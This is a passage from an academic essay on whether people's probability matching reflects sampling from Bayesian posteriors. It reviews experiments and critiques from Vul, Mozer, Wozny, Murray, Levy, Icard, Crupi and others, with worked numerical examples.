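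People seem to come fairly close to this standard on some tasks and miss it on others. In planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, and their choices matched those of the best strategy about 55% of the time. But when people make a series of perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, they tend to stop too late, collecting more evidence than would maximise their reward rate.

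The most controversial part of the method is that researchers can revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus call the theory a "strategic retreat" from the claim that people are optimal. They argue that the theory becomes empty if any limit of the brain can excuse a departure from optimality, since whatever the brain does depends on how it is built. They also doubt that people balance effort against accuracy well, citing people who drive drunk or die while taking selfies.

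The calculation by Vul and colleagues shows how easily a researcher could choose the costs to fit the data. With p unknown and wrong answers penalised, a cost ratio of 5 makes one sample best, so someone who followed the rule would match. A ratio of 450 makes 21 samples best, and that person would come close to maximising. If a researcher picks the ratio that makes people's choices optimal after seeing how often they choose the likelier light, the result is no more informative than a prior invented to justify a set of guesses.

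Other commentators want to restrict what researchers can assume. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that researchers cite limited time in one area, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third. They propose a single limit on how much information the mind can store or transmit, which would cover all of these. Cvetomir Dimov recommends taking the limits from a detailed model of the whole mind, such as John Anderson's ACT-R, which researchers have tested on hundreds of tasks.

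Lieder and Griffiths reply that limits on time and memory are different, so one measure won't cover everything. They accept that careless assumptions about costs can make a model fit behaviour that is simply irrational, and they say that researchers should ideally measure the costs independently. When that isn't possible, a model should have to predict results it wasn't designed to fit. They say they assume that people use their resources well in order to find promising hypotheses about how the mind works, not to excuse mistakes, and that the assumption can be useful even if people fall short. An occasional foolish decision doesn't refute their theory, because it concerns how well a strategy performs on average across the situations a person is adapted to.

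This defence is reasonable for a research method, but it makes matching harder to justify. Lieder and Griffiths say that a strategy can serve as a standard for how people should think only once researchers have established the relevant limits empirically. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) had already asked which constraints modellers should assume and when. The claim that one sample is enough depends crucially on how long a sample takes, and Vul and colleagues guessed that time.

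Varying the time between trials could better test whether people maximise their reward rate. If they do, those who face longer delays should draw more samples and choose the likelier option more often, because each sample adds proportionally less to the length of a trial. Response times could also help, because a model like the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler has to fit them as well as how often people match. A researcher therefore can't set the time per sample just to explain the matching.

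## Whether individuals sample from their beliefs

The argument about time explains why a person might stop after one mental sample, but it doesn't show that anyone does. A group's answers can match a posterior even if no individual member's answers do, so researchers have to look at the pattern of each person's answers.

There are two main alternatives to the sampling explanation. One is sparse knowledge, where each person knows only a few cases or a single rule and answers from that. The other is noise, where each person aims for the most probable answer but makes random errors in perceiving, remembering or calculating. Either can make people disagree in roughly the proportions that a posterior predicts.

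### One rule for seven objects

In a typical experiment on category learning, people study objects that belong to category A or category B and then sort some new ones. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) proposed a Bayesian model of this task whose hypotheses are logical rules, such as "large and red, or small and round". An ideal learner works out the posterior probability of every rule, then finds the probability that a new object belongs in A by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that put it there. According to Vul and colleagues, the share of people who put each object in A fits these probabilities almost perfectly.

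This doesn't tell us what any one person did. Suppose only two rules are still plausible after training, with posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first puts seven new objects in A, and the second puts all seven in B. People could then sort the objects in several ways:

| How each person decides | All seven in A | All seven in B | Some in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers both rules and picks the likelier category | 100% | 0% | 0% |
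| Draws a new rule for every object | 3% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Draws one rule and keeps it | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The last two methods both lead 60% of people to put any given object in A, so only patterns across objects can distinguish them.

Goodman's team examined these patterns for more than 100 people in an experiment that Robert Nosofsky and colleagues had published in 1994. The ideal learner was poor at predicting individual patterns across seven test objects, even allowing for random errors on each object. The patterns looked much more like the last row of the table. Each person seemed to apply one or a few rules throughout, and more people used the rules with higher posterior probabilities.

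Separate random errors on each object would have broken up these patterns, so the patterns are good evidence against that kind of noise, but weaker evidence for sampling. Someone who tried out rules during training and kept the first one that worked would also apply it throughout, and many such people would end up with rules that the training evidence supports. Asking each question twice wouldn't show whether people sample, because someone who samples a rule and keeps it would give the same answer both times, as would someone with a fixed opinion.

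The sampling defence also works only if people behave differently in the light task, drawing a new sample for each prediction. Vul and colleagues argue that they would, because a general rule can serve many decisions while an imagined outcome is useful for only one. That is reasonable, but it means the defence can accommodate both consistent and inconsistent people, depending on what the theorist assumes they sample.

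### Predicting how long a cake will bake

In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities. For example, they said how long a cake had been in the oven and asked for its total baking time, or quoted the fifth line of a poem and asked how many lines the poem had. They covered eight topics, and between 126 and 197 people answered questions on each.

Their Bayesian model starts from the real distribution of baking times, poem lengths and so on. It assumes that the question is equally likely to come at any moment during the baking, so a total of t minutes has a likelihood proportional to 1/t if t is longer than the time so far, and zero otherwise. The model's prediction is the posterior median. For most topics, the median of people's answers was very close to this prediction.

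Suppose cakes take 30, 45, 60 or 90 minutes to bake, all equally often, and one has been in the oven for 40. The 30-minute time is ruled out, and the other three have posterior probabilities in the ratio 1/45 to 1/60 to 1/90, or 4 to 3 to 2. The median is 60 minutes, so everyone who followed the model would say 60. If people each drew one sample from the posterior instead, they would say 45, 60 or 90 in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2.

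For seven of the topics, Vul and colleagues compared the full distribution of people's answers with the posterior. They checked, for example, whether the value that a quarter of the answers fell below also had a quarter of the posterior probability below it. Across all seven topics combined, the two distributions matched closely, although predictions of life spans were less spread out than the posterior. If everyone had given the median with a small random error, there would be no particular reason to expect the spread of answers to match the posterior.

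Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, proposed a much simpler explanation. A person who hears about the cake does the following:

1. Remember two cakes.
2. Ignore any that took less time than this one has already had.
3. Give the shorter of the remaining times.
4. If neither cake is left, add 30% to the time so far.

With the imaginary cakes above, this gives almost the same answers as sampling from the posterior:

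| Predicted total | One sample from the posterior | Two remembered cakes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 44% | 44% |
| 52 minutes (the guess in step 4) | 0% | 6% |
| 60 minutes | 33% | 31% |
| 90 minutes | 22% | 19% |

The second method works because choosing the shorter time favours short totals, as the likelihood does in the Bayesian model. People can use it without calculating a posterior or knowing how baking times are distributed.

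When Mozer and colleagues compared both models with people's median answers, the model that uses two remembered cases had a smaller error than the Bayesian model on six of the eight topics. The two-case model did worst on life spans, because a person who couldn't think of anyone older than 96 would predict that a 96-year-old would live 30% longer, to about 125. Changing the 30% to 3% for this topic fixed the problem, and Mozer and colleagues defend the change by arguing that people know how rarely anyone lives that long. They made the change after seeing the failure, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum had also adjusted the Bayesian model to fit people's answers. People's predictions about the reigns of pharaohs fitted the historical data poorly, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum replaced the real distribution with one based on those predictions.

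People's answers were also at least as variable as the two-case model predicts, so Mozer and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the medians to combining many people's answers. They compare it to a 1906 competition to guess an ox's weight, where the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. If the model had needed 20 remembered cases to explain the data, they would not have considered it a different kind of theory from the Bayesian one. Because it needs only two, they think the accounts "have to be viewed as qualitatively distinct".

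Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples can be enough for a good decision. But the two sides also disagree about how much people know. A person may know a great deal about baking times but sample very little of that knowledge, or may know about only two cakes, and one prediction per person isn't enough to tell which is true.

### Asking the same person again

A second guess can help. Write a person's guess as

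guess = m + b + e

where m is the average over everyone, b is an error that this person makes every time, and e is a new error for each guess. If b has variance B and e has variance S, the correlation between two guesses by one person is B / (B + S). Averaging those two guesses leaves an error variance of B + S/2 around m, while averaging guesses from two different people leaves (B + S)/2.

If people always answer from the same few remembered cases, S is zero and a person's second guess adds nothing. If everyone shares the same beliefs and draws a new sample each time, B is zero and a person's second guess is as useful as a guess from someone else.

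Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tried this in 2008 with questions about little-known quantities. According to Vul and colleagues, two guesses from one person contained independent errors, and the guesses became less correlated as more time passed between them. This counts against the simplest version of sparse knowledge. It doesn't rule out noise, because slips in recalling or expressing a fixed belief also add to S, and averaging reduces their effect in the same way.

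Vul and colleagues ran a similar test in which people guessed the prices of products such as diamond rings and snowboards several times. The differences between people's average guesses closely tracked how much real prices vary, but each person's own guesses varied much less than real prices do.

People could produce this pattern either by reusing a few samples or by knowing only a few prices. Suppose snowboard prices have a standard deviation of $100. In one group, everyone knows the full range of prices, but each person thinks of two at the start and picks one of those two at random for every guess. In a second group, each person has only ever seen two prices and picks between them in the same way. In both groups, one person's guesses typically have a standard deviation of about $71, and people's average guesses also have a standard deviation of about $71. No analysis of a single session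 could tell the groups apart. After a month, though, only people in the first group would think of new prices.

That is why the fall in correlation over time matters. Vul and colleagues also cite a study by Hourihan and Benjamin in which people with lower working memory capacity gave less correlated guesses, as expected if the correlation comes from remembering earlier samples. In a visual attention task where people couldn't reuse samples, repeated guesses looked like independent draws from one distribution. Vul and colleagues conclude that reuse probably matters more than biased beliefs. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from other tasks, and the price data fit either explanation.

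### Deciding whether a sound and a light belong together

*Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) also tested individuals, using a perception task. Its 146 participants sat in front of a dark screen that hid five loudspeakers. In each of 525 trials, they heard a very short burst of noise, saw a brief spot of light, or both, and moved a cursor to where they thought each had come from. The sound and light could come from the same place or different ones.

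The best estimate of where the sound came from depends on whether it shares a source with the light. If it does, the light helps, because people locate lights much more precisely than sounds. Suppose the best estimate is 2 degrees to the right if there is one source and 10 degrees if there are two, and the posterior probability of two sources is 0.7. Wozny and colleagues compared three strategies. Someone who averages the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, says 7.6 degrees, which minimises the average squared error. Someone who selects the more probable explanation says 10 degrees. Someone who matches the probabilities says 10 degrees in 70% of such trials and 2 degrees in the other 30%. All these answers would vary a little because sight and hearing are imprecise.

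Wozny and colleagues fitted each strategy to each person's answers by adjusting four numbers, which represented the precision of sight, the precision of hearing, a bias towards the centre and the prior probability of a single source. For 110 people, the best strategy made their answers at least 20 times as probable as the next best did. Matching fitted best for 82 of these people, averaging for 18 and selection for 10. Among all 146 people, matching fitted best for 64%.

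These people seem to have matched the probability of a hidden cause, which is closer to posterior matching than anything in the light task. Wozny and colleagues suggest that the nervous system samples an explanation on each trial, but every model they compared assumed that people calculate the probability of a single source exactly from what they have sensed. Matching is equivalent to choosing an explanation using a threshold that varies randomly between 0 and 1 across trials. Wozny and colleagues also allowed for fixed thresholds other than one half, and matching still fitted 72% of people best. But they didn't test models in which the threshold varied over a narrower range, or in which people made random errors in calculating the probability. The study is therefore good evidence that most people switched unpredictably between explanations, but weaker evidence that they did so by sampling.

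The result may also depend on the task. In an earlier experiment on locating sounds and lights, 19 people gave answers that fitted averaging, not the two clusters that selection or matching would produce.

### Showing the same picture twice

Murray, Patel and Yee (2015) compared matching with noise directly in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*. They showed people exactly the same pictures twice, including the random speckles, and measured how often people gave the same answer both times.

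A matcher who is unsure has to answer almost at random. Someone who always gives the most probable answer can be just as unsure and still be perfectly consistent, because the same picture leads to the same answer. If the evidence in a picture gives one answer a posterior probability of 0.6, a person repeats their answer with these probabilities:

| How the person answers | Chance of the same answer twice |
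|---|---|
| One new sample each time | 52% |
| Three new samples each time | 54% |
| 21 new samples each time | 71% |
| The most probable answer, with no internal noise | 100% |

Internal noise, meaning random variation in a person's own perception, would lower the last figure, but its effect differs from that of matching as the task gets harder. The ratio of internal noise to the noise in the pictures should stay about the same when the signal becomes fainter. For a matcher, the apparent ratio rises steeply on hard trials, because the calculation counts the matcher's random choices as internal noise.

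In their first experiment, three graduate students practiced in such tasks each completed almost 10,000 trials. A faint white spot and a faint black spot appeared one after the other among random speckles, and the student said which came first. For a matcher with no internal noise, the apparent ratio would have doubled from 0.93 when 75% of answers were correct to 1.89 when 58% were, but for all three students it stayed roughly constant. On hard trials it was lower than posterior matching could produce, so these students were not matching. The table suggests that a sampler drawing three samples instead of one would hardly have been consistent enough.

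Murray and colleagues also looked at efficiency, the square of the ratio between a person's sensitivity to a signal and an ideal observer's. When 60% of answers are correct, a posterior matcher's efficiency can't exceed 26%, even if it uses the evidence perfectly up to the moment of choice. In earlier work by Horace Barlow on detecting symmetry, people reached an efficiency of 50%. In another experiment, on detecting contrast differences, people reached 83%, where a matcher's limit is 44%.

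Beginners are harder to judge. In a second experiment, 21 undergraduates gave usable results in a 40-minute version of the task. Murray and colleagues ruled out posterior matching without internal noise because 17 of the 21 showed a smaller rise on hard trials than it predicts. They couldn't rule out matching combined with internal noise, partly because each person completed few repeated trials in the short session.

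Murray and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to match when they perceive a signal clearly but can interpret it in more than one way than when the signal is too faint to perceive well. The deer story is clearly a case of ambiguity. The sound and light are partly so, because people noticed both but had to decide whether they shared a source. Vul and colleagues had already limited their claim in a similar way, noting that decisions in basic sensory and motor tasks often come much closer to the Bayesian ideal than decisions based on few samples would.

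### Guessing which cage the balls came from

Sampling should therefore be easier to find in simple reasoning tasks, where people can see all the evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed several such experiments. In the largest, which Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether ran in California, students knew that a certain letter was on two-thirds of the balls in bingo cage A and half of those in cage B. They also knew the prior probability of each cage. They saw six balls drawn with replacement from one of the cages and said which cage it was.

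An ideal Bayesian would be right about 70% of the time, and the 221 students whose data Mu and colleagues analysed did 93% as well. If the three priors in the experiment were equally common, someone who matched the posterior, by drawing one sample from it per choice, would be right about 60% of the time, which is 86% of the ideal. Someone who drew three samples per choice would reach 91% of the ideal, and someone who drew five would reach 93%, the same as the students.

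A model without sampling can also explain the choices. Mu and colleagues fitted a model in which people may give the wrong weight to the prior or to the balls, and then choose with some random error. The model fit the choices well, and its estimates differed widely between students. About half gave the balls too much weight relative to the prior, so they couldn't have been sampling from the correct posterior, however many samples they drew.

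Researchers can also infer little about people's beliefs from their choices alone. One student might have fairly accurate beliefs but make frequent random errors in choosing. Another might have beliefs that hardly ever move from 50% but almost never choose the less likely cage. Mu and colleagues show that two such people can make nearly identical choices, because choices depend on how large the difference in probability is relative to the error.

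Some of the students could win $10 for a correct answer on one randomly chosen trial. With at most 20 trials, each correct answer was worth at least 50 cents on average. These students did 93.5% as well as the ideal and the unpaid students 92.3%, which is not a significant difference. If people draw more samples when more is at stake, as the comparison of 25 light experiments suggested, we would expect a clearer effect of payment.

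In two later experiments by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, people stated the probability of each cage instead of choosing one. In the laboratory version, with 22 people, Mu and colleagues classified 45% as having roughly correct beliefs with a lot of random error, and the others as giving too much weight to the prior. In the online version, they put nobody in the first group.

### From samples to stated probabilities

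A person who samples has to do something extra to state a probability. Imagine someone who thinks of a single winter day, finds that it is icy, and concludes that every winter day is icy. To avoid such extremes, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people combine their samples with a general prior about probabilities. If S of N imagined days are icy, the person's estimate is

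(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, one icy day out of one gives an estimate of two-thirds. If the person's underlying probability for an event is P, the average estimate is

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

Costello and Watts had already proposed a rival theory in which people recall cases and count them, but misread each one with probability d. Their average estimate is

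(1 − 2d)P + d

The two formulas are identical if d = β / (N + 2β). For example, eight imagined days with β = 1 have the same effect as misreading one day in ten, and both turn a 90% probability into an average estimate of 82%. It can therefore be impossible to tell from average estimates of single events whether a person is hedging sensibly or has a bad memory.

The theories differ on how people estimate conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the Bayesian sampler, people estimate these the same way as any other probability, but in Costello and Watts's theory, they divide one count by another, and both counts are subject to misreading.

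To see why this matters, suppose that 10% of days are both icy and frosty and the rest are neither. Probability theory requires that

P(icy) = P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty)

With the numbers above, the Bayesian sampler estimates the left side as 0.18 and the right side as 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82, or about 0.24. If the two kinds of weather occur together on 90% of days instead, the left side is 0.82 and the right side is about 0.76. In Costello and Watts's theory, the two sides are equal on average in both cases, because the misread counts cancel out.

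Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about icy and frosty weather, both rare in England, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, both common. They tested four rules of this kind on each pair. Seven of the eight results departed from probability theory in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also gave the best account of the average estimates of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84 in a second experiment with pairs such as cold and rainy.

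The full spread of people's answers gave a less clear result. The Bayesian sampler fitted better when Zhu and colleagues assumed that people drew at most 17 samples. When they allowed more, the noise theory did about equally well in the first experiment and better in the second. They add that the noise theory could match the Bayesian sampler's average predictions with the assumption that people recall only frosty days when judging how many frosty days are icy. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people form conditional probabilities than about whether noise or a prior makes their estimates less extreme.

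They also can't show that people sample at all, because both theories assume that they do. In Costello and Watts's theory, people draw cases from memory and misread some of them. A stronger test would look for a result that depends on which cases come to mind, since random misreading at a fixed rate affects all cases alike.

Zhu and colleagues describe experiments on "unpacking", in which people judge the probability of death from natural causes, or of "death from heart attack, cancer, and other natural causes". Naming common examples raises people's estimates and naming rare ones lowers them, even though the phrases cover the same deaths. Misreading at a fixed rate can't produce this difference. A person who starts from the examples in the question and moves on to similar ones could produce it, because common examples lead to many others and rare ones don't. Similarly, when people name as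 many animals as they can, neighbouring animals in their lists tend to be related.

Later versions of the theory, such as the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, therefore assume that each sample depends on the one before. The unpacking results support sampling over simple noise more clearly than any of the matching results do. But the sampling they support depends on where a person starts, and it needn't produce posterior matching.

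## Whether the sampling defence keeps the original ideal

If future experiments show that people answer from a few mental samples, psychologists would have learned something important about how people think. But their original explanation of people's behaviour might still be wrong, because it compared people to ideal Bayesians, and an ideal Bayesian wouldn't stop after one sample.

### What the ideal was supposed to explain

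In its most ambitious form, rational analysis combines three claims:

- What people do is the right answer to a problem they face.
- They do it because it is the right answer.
- Psychologists can know this without knowing how the mind produces the answer.

Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, describe a task in which all three could be true. A person sees a white bar and says whether it belongs to category A or category B. The categories are equally common. Bars in A average 10 cm and bars in B average 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bar of x cm belongs to B is

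1 / (1 + e^(22 − 2x))

The probability that "B" is correct is 0.5 at 11 cm, 0.73 at 11.5 cm and 0.88 at 12 cm. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to answer "B" for every bar longer than 11 cm and "A" for every shorter one, which is right 84% of the time.

A person could follow this policy by calculating the posterior for each bar, or by comparing each bar with a remembered length of 11 cm. Both methods always give the same answers, so a psychologist can check whether people answer correctly without knowing which method they use.

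It is harder to show that people give these answers because the answers are right. Zednik and Jäkel cite David Danks's 2008 point that people might behave optimally by historical accident or because they have no other options. Being right explains the behaviour only if it helped produce that behaviour, for example because people kept the habits that worked.

In practice, people rarely switch from "A" to "B" exactly at 11 cm. Suppose someone calls 11.5 cm bars "B" about 73% of the time. They might see the bars perfectly and match the posterior, or they might always apply the 11 cm rule but misjudge lengths with a standard deviation of about 0.85 cm. At every length, the two explanations predict rates of "B" answers within one percentage point of each other. But someone who misjudges lengths is choosing as well as their eyesight allows, while a matcher is wasting good information. Letting the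 person measure the bars with a ruler would distinguish the two explanations, because someone who had been misjudging lengths would then make the ideal choice every time, while a matcher would still match.

### Why approximating Bayes isn't being Bayesian

Levy, in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that most current Bayesian models couldn't show people to be rational even if they fitted behaviour perfectly. The argument is about epistemic rationality, which means having the right beliefs given the evidence, as opposed to choosing well given one's goals:

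1. An epistemically rational person has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and revises them by Bayes' rule. (Levy takes this standard for granted, as most Bayesian modellers do.)
2. Modellers now usually assume that exact Bayesian inference is too hard for people, who use shortcuts such as drawing a few samples.
3. People who use these shortcuts can depart a long way from the laws of probability.
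4. So the success of such a model wouldn't show that people meet the standard.

Levy's main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In a model by Battaglia and colleagues, people mentally simulate the tower a few times using rough physics. The results are consistent with three to seven simulations per judgment. But Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people in such experiments sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, they might think the tower is more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of its blue ones than to fall at all. Supporters of the model have suggested that people imagine only part of the scene. Levy replies that people are still making a mistake, even though this may well explain why.

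Beliefs based on a few samples can also be surprisingly inaccurate. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, reviews proofs that Bayesian beliefs are the most accurate ones available, given a suitable measure of accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's degree of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If the left light comes on with probability 0.7, someone who believes exactly that will score 0.21 on average. Someone who draws k samples and believes whatever proportion of them were "left" will score

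0.21 × (1 + 1/k)

on average, which is 0.42 for one sample, 0.28 for three and 0.252 for five. Someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. So a person who takes five samples at face value has slightly less accurate beliefs than someone who knows nothing about the lights, even though those samples would lead them to predict the likelier light 84% of the time. Hedging in the way the Bayesian Sampler describes would improve the score, but with one sample it would still be no better than saying 50%. Levy is therefore right to separate beliefs from choices, because a few samples can be adequate for choosing and poor as a basis for belief.

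Levy considers the reply that people are at least approximately rational. He says an approximation is normally either a deliberate attempt to solve a problem with less effort or a method that gets very close to the right answer. A physicist who simulates the orbits of several bodies because the equations are too hard is approximating in both senses. Most modellers don't suppose that people simplify deliberately, and a few samples don't get very close. If a tower has a 70% chance of falling, an estimate based on five imagined runs will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, and it would take 2,100 runs to reduce that to one point. Levy suspects that the reply confuses the model with the mind. Statisticians call sampling methods approximations because they run them long enough to get accurate results, so the name doesn't show that a person who takes only a few samples is approximately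 Bayesian.

The point about intentions seems the weaker part of this reply, since a process can come close to the right answer without anyone intending it to. A defender could also measure closeness by people's choices instead of their beliefs, but that doesn't help the case for matching much. At 70/30 odds, using one sample per prediction achieves 40% of the gain in accuracy that maximising has over guessing at random. With three hypotheses at probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it achieves only 10%.

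Others might reply that people are rational given their limited resources. Levy answers that this changes the question, because making the best use of time and effort serves one's goals, while epistemic rationality is about believing what the evidence supports. We might judge everyday thinking by a more forgiving standard, but we would still need the stricter one, for example in science, and Levy doubts that the forgiving standard could replace it altogether. The philosopher Thorstad is more optimistic about combining the two, and distinguishes two types of normative ideal so that an account of bounded rationality can be compatible with ideal epistemology.

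Levy's answer is convincing when the claim is about people's beliefs, as it is in most Bayesian models of inference. It is less convincing for the two-light task, where people can know the odds exactly and still match. Matching there is a failure to choose well, which an appeal to limited resources at least addresses.

### Whether a tendency to sample is a belief

Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, offers a way to reject Levy's third step. Perhaps a person's degree of belief in something just is their tendency to imagine it when they consider what might be the case. Someone who tends to imagine the left light coming on 70% of the time then believes to degree 0.7 that it will, however few times they actually imagine it.

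Icard illustrates this with a small network that represents what people know about rooms. Its five units stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Each pair of units has a connection, which is positive for things that tend to occur together, such as stoves and sinks, and negative for things that don't, such as stoves and chairs. The network repeatedly picks a unit and switches it on or off at random, with a probability that depends on which other units are on. The chair is on 81% of the time if the window and lamp are kept on, and 24% of the time if the stove and sink are kept on instead. There are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities of this sort, but the network needs only ten connections and doesn't store any of the probabilities.

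Icard counts such tendencies as a person's probabilities if they reflect how things look to that person, respond to evidence, and combine with the person's values to guide action. A child whose imagination produces "cattails" 80% of the time can therefore have exactly the belief that the Bayesian model prescribes, even if the child imagines only one cause before answering. The Brier score would then measure the inaccuracy of the child's answer, not of the belief behind it.

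The sampling defence keeps an important part of the ideal but makes another part trivial. Icard points out that sampling tendencies obey the laws of probability automatically, because they are probabilities. A loaded die obeys those laws too, so finding that people's beliefs are coherent in this sense would not tell us how well they reason. Finding that their tendencies change with the evidence as Bayes' rule requires would still be informative, but the unpacking results suggest that these tendencies often depend on the wording of the question.

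Icard's account also has trouble with cases in which people readily imagine an unlikely danger. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately imagine a poisonous one, although most snakes on that trail are harmless. Some theorists say that people sample disasters more often than their probabilities warrant. But on Icard's account the tendency to imagine something is the belief in it, so Icard asks, "Overweighted with respect to what?" Icard tentatively answers that the hiker, at least unconsciously, believes the snake is probably dangerous. A theorist who accepts this can't also say that the hiker has an accurate posterior and samples from it unfairly.

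Icard raises the hardest case for sampling. People asked to guess a single roll of a die with five red faces and one green will say red. If they relied on one sample, they would say green a sixth of the time, and with three samples, about 7% of the time. (Icard gives one in 54 for three samples, but the probability of two or more greens is two in 27.) Icard concludes that people don't sample when the answer is obvious, and suggests that they do when a problem is difficult but not too difficult, but admits that this is vague.

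Yet, as Icard notes, people do sometimes match when they guess a long series of rolls of such a die. If they predict each roll by imagining it, they should be as likely to say green for a single roll as for any roll in a series. Expectation matching explains the difference between a single roll and a series more easily, because only a series has an expected number of greens to copy. Similarly, James and Koehler found more matching in ten rounds of the same game than in ten different games.

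### Whether people match because it is rational

Even if one sample were the best that people could manage, it would be another matter to show that this is why they stop there. Danks and Eberhardt (2011), in *Keeping Bayesian models rational*, argue that modellers who add algorithms to Bayesian models will lose the explanatory benefit of rationality unless they also develop an account of what makes an algorithm rational. Applied to sampling, the reasoning is roughly this:

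1. A Bayesian model explains why people give an answer by showing that it is the right one.
2. People who draw one sample often give another answer, which is wrong by the same standard.
3. The original explanation doesn't cover that answer, so the algorithm has to explain it.
4. Rationality can still be part of the explanation if it is rational to use that algorithm, but Bayes' rule doesn't say which algorithms it is rational to use.

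Choices made by sampling aren't rational just because sampling would eventually lead to the right answer. Someone who guesses at random for a thousand trials and then maximises will also get there eventually, but nobody would call the first thousand guesses rational for that reason.

Resource rationality is an obvious candidate for the missing standard. Icard (2018), in *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis*, proposes a notion of rationality for agents with limited computing power and requires it to be independently motivated. That requirement is essential, because a standard chosen to make matching rational couldn't explain why people match. But an independently motivated standard would count against matching in the light task, where remembering the likelier light works better than drawing new samples, though perhaps not for a one-off question such as what gave the deer itchy spots.

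Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, think the trouble starts with a confusion between two uses of rational analysis. In what they call the constructive use, a theorist assumes that people are rational in order to come up with a model. They have no objection to this, because the theorist still has to find out whether the model is true. In the inferential use, the theorist ends up concluding that people are rational:

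1. The theorist builds a Bayesian model and adjusts it until it fits the known results.
2. A non-Bayesian model also fits those results, so the theorist decides that the data can't settle which is better.
3. The theorist prefers the Bayesian model because it has a rational justification.
4. Since the Bayesian model is now the accepted one, people must be rational.

Crupi and Calzavarini object to the second step because fitting known results is weak evidence for a model. But a result does favour a model that predicted it over one that had to be adjusted to fit it. They object to the third step because how people ought to think isn't evidence of how they do think.

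Their main example is a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they would turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Only E and 7 could disprove the rule, but most people choose E and 2. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger deck and pick the ones that would give them the most information about that deck.

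Whether this makes people's choices rational depends on the deck. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule holds throughout the deck and a 50% chance that the letters and numbers are unrelated. The table shows how much turning over each card would reduce this uncertainty on average, where 1 means removing it completely.

| Card | 22% vowels, 27% even numbers | 19% vowels, 50% even numbers |
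|---|---|---|
| E | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| K | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The first column uses typical figures from Oaksford and Chater and ranks the cards in the order people favour them. The second uses the share of vowels in the alphabet and of even numbers among the digits, which makes E and 7 the best choices, as Wason thought. Oaksford and Chater's assumption that both properties are rare may well be reasonable for everyday rules. But a theorist who picks the first column's figures because they reproduce people's choices can't treat those choices as evidence that people are rational.

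Several theories can produce answers that roughly match a posterior, including the model by Mozer and colleagues in which people remember two cases. Psychologists may prefer the theory that people sample from the posterior because it makes people look more rational, but it would be a mistake to treat that preference as evidence.

Hahn defends giving rational models some special weight. People often try to do something sensible, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that they succeed. We do this in conversation when we choose the most sensible interpretation of an ambiguous remark, then revise it if the speaker says something that doesn't fit. On this view, theorists assume that people are rational because they think it likely, not merely because people should be.

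That is a fair description of how a careful theorist might proceed, and it answers part of Crupi and Calzavarini's complaint. But the assumption should be dropped if the evidence contradicts it, and matching is some of the evidence against it. In the experiments by Barlow and colleagues, many people correctly judged that maximising would win more but still recommended matching. To interpret these people charitably, we would have to find something they wanted more than winning, and the experiments give little sign of what that might be.

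### What a theorist has to know about a sampler

Jones and Love's 2011 article is the best-known attack on rational explanations that leave out mechanisms. In the abstract, which the blog post *How good are Bayesian models of cognition?* (2011) reproduces, they describe much Bayesian research as trying to explain behaviour "from rational principles alone". In the accounts given by Hahn and by Zednik and Jäkel, their objection is that claims of optimality mean little on their own. Most modellers don't measure the environment or study mental processes, so they have few constraints on what they can call optimal, and it is unclear what a successful model implies about the mind. Jones and Love compare this approach with behaviourism, whose followers thought they could explain behaviour without describing what goes on in the mind.

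*Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love's (2011) reply to commentators, contrasts this "Bayesian Fundamentalism" with a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines rational and mechanistic considerations. In their commentary, *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues answer that the criticism would be a necessary corrective if any fundamentalists existed, but that Bayesian researchers already care a great deal about algorithms and the structure of the environment. Another commentary, *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011), responds that research on mechanisms depends heavily on the abstract work that Jones and Love criticise.

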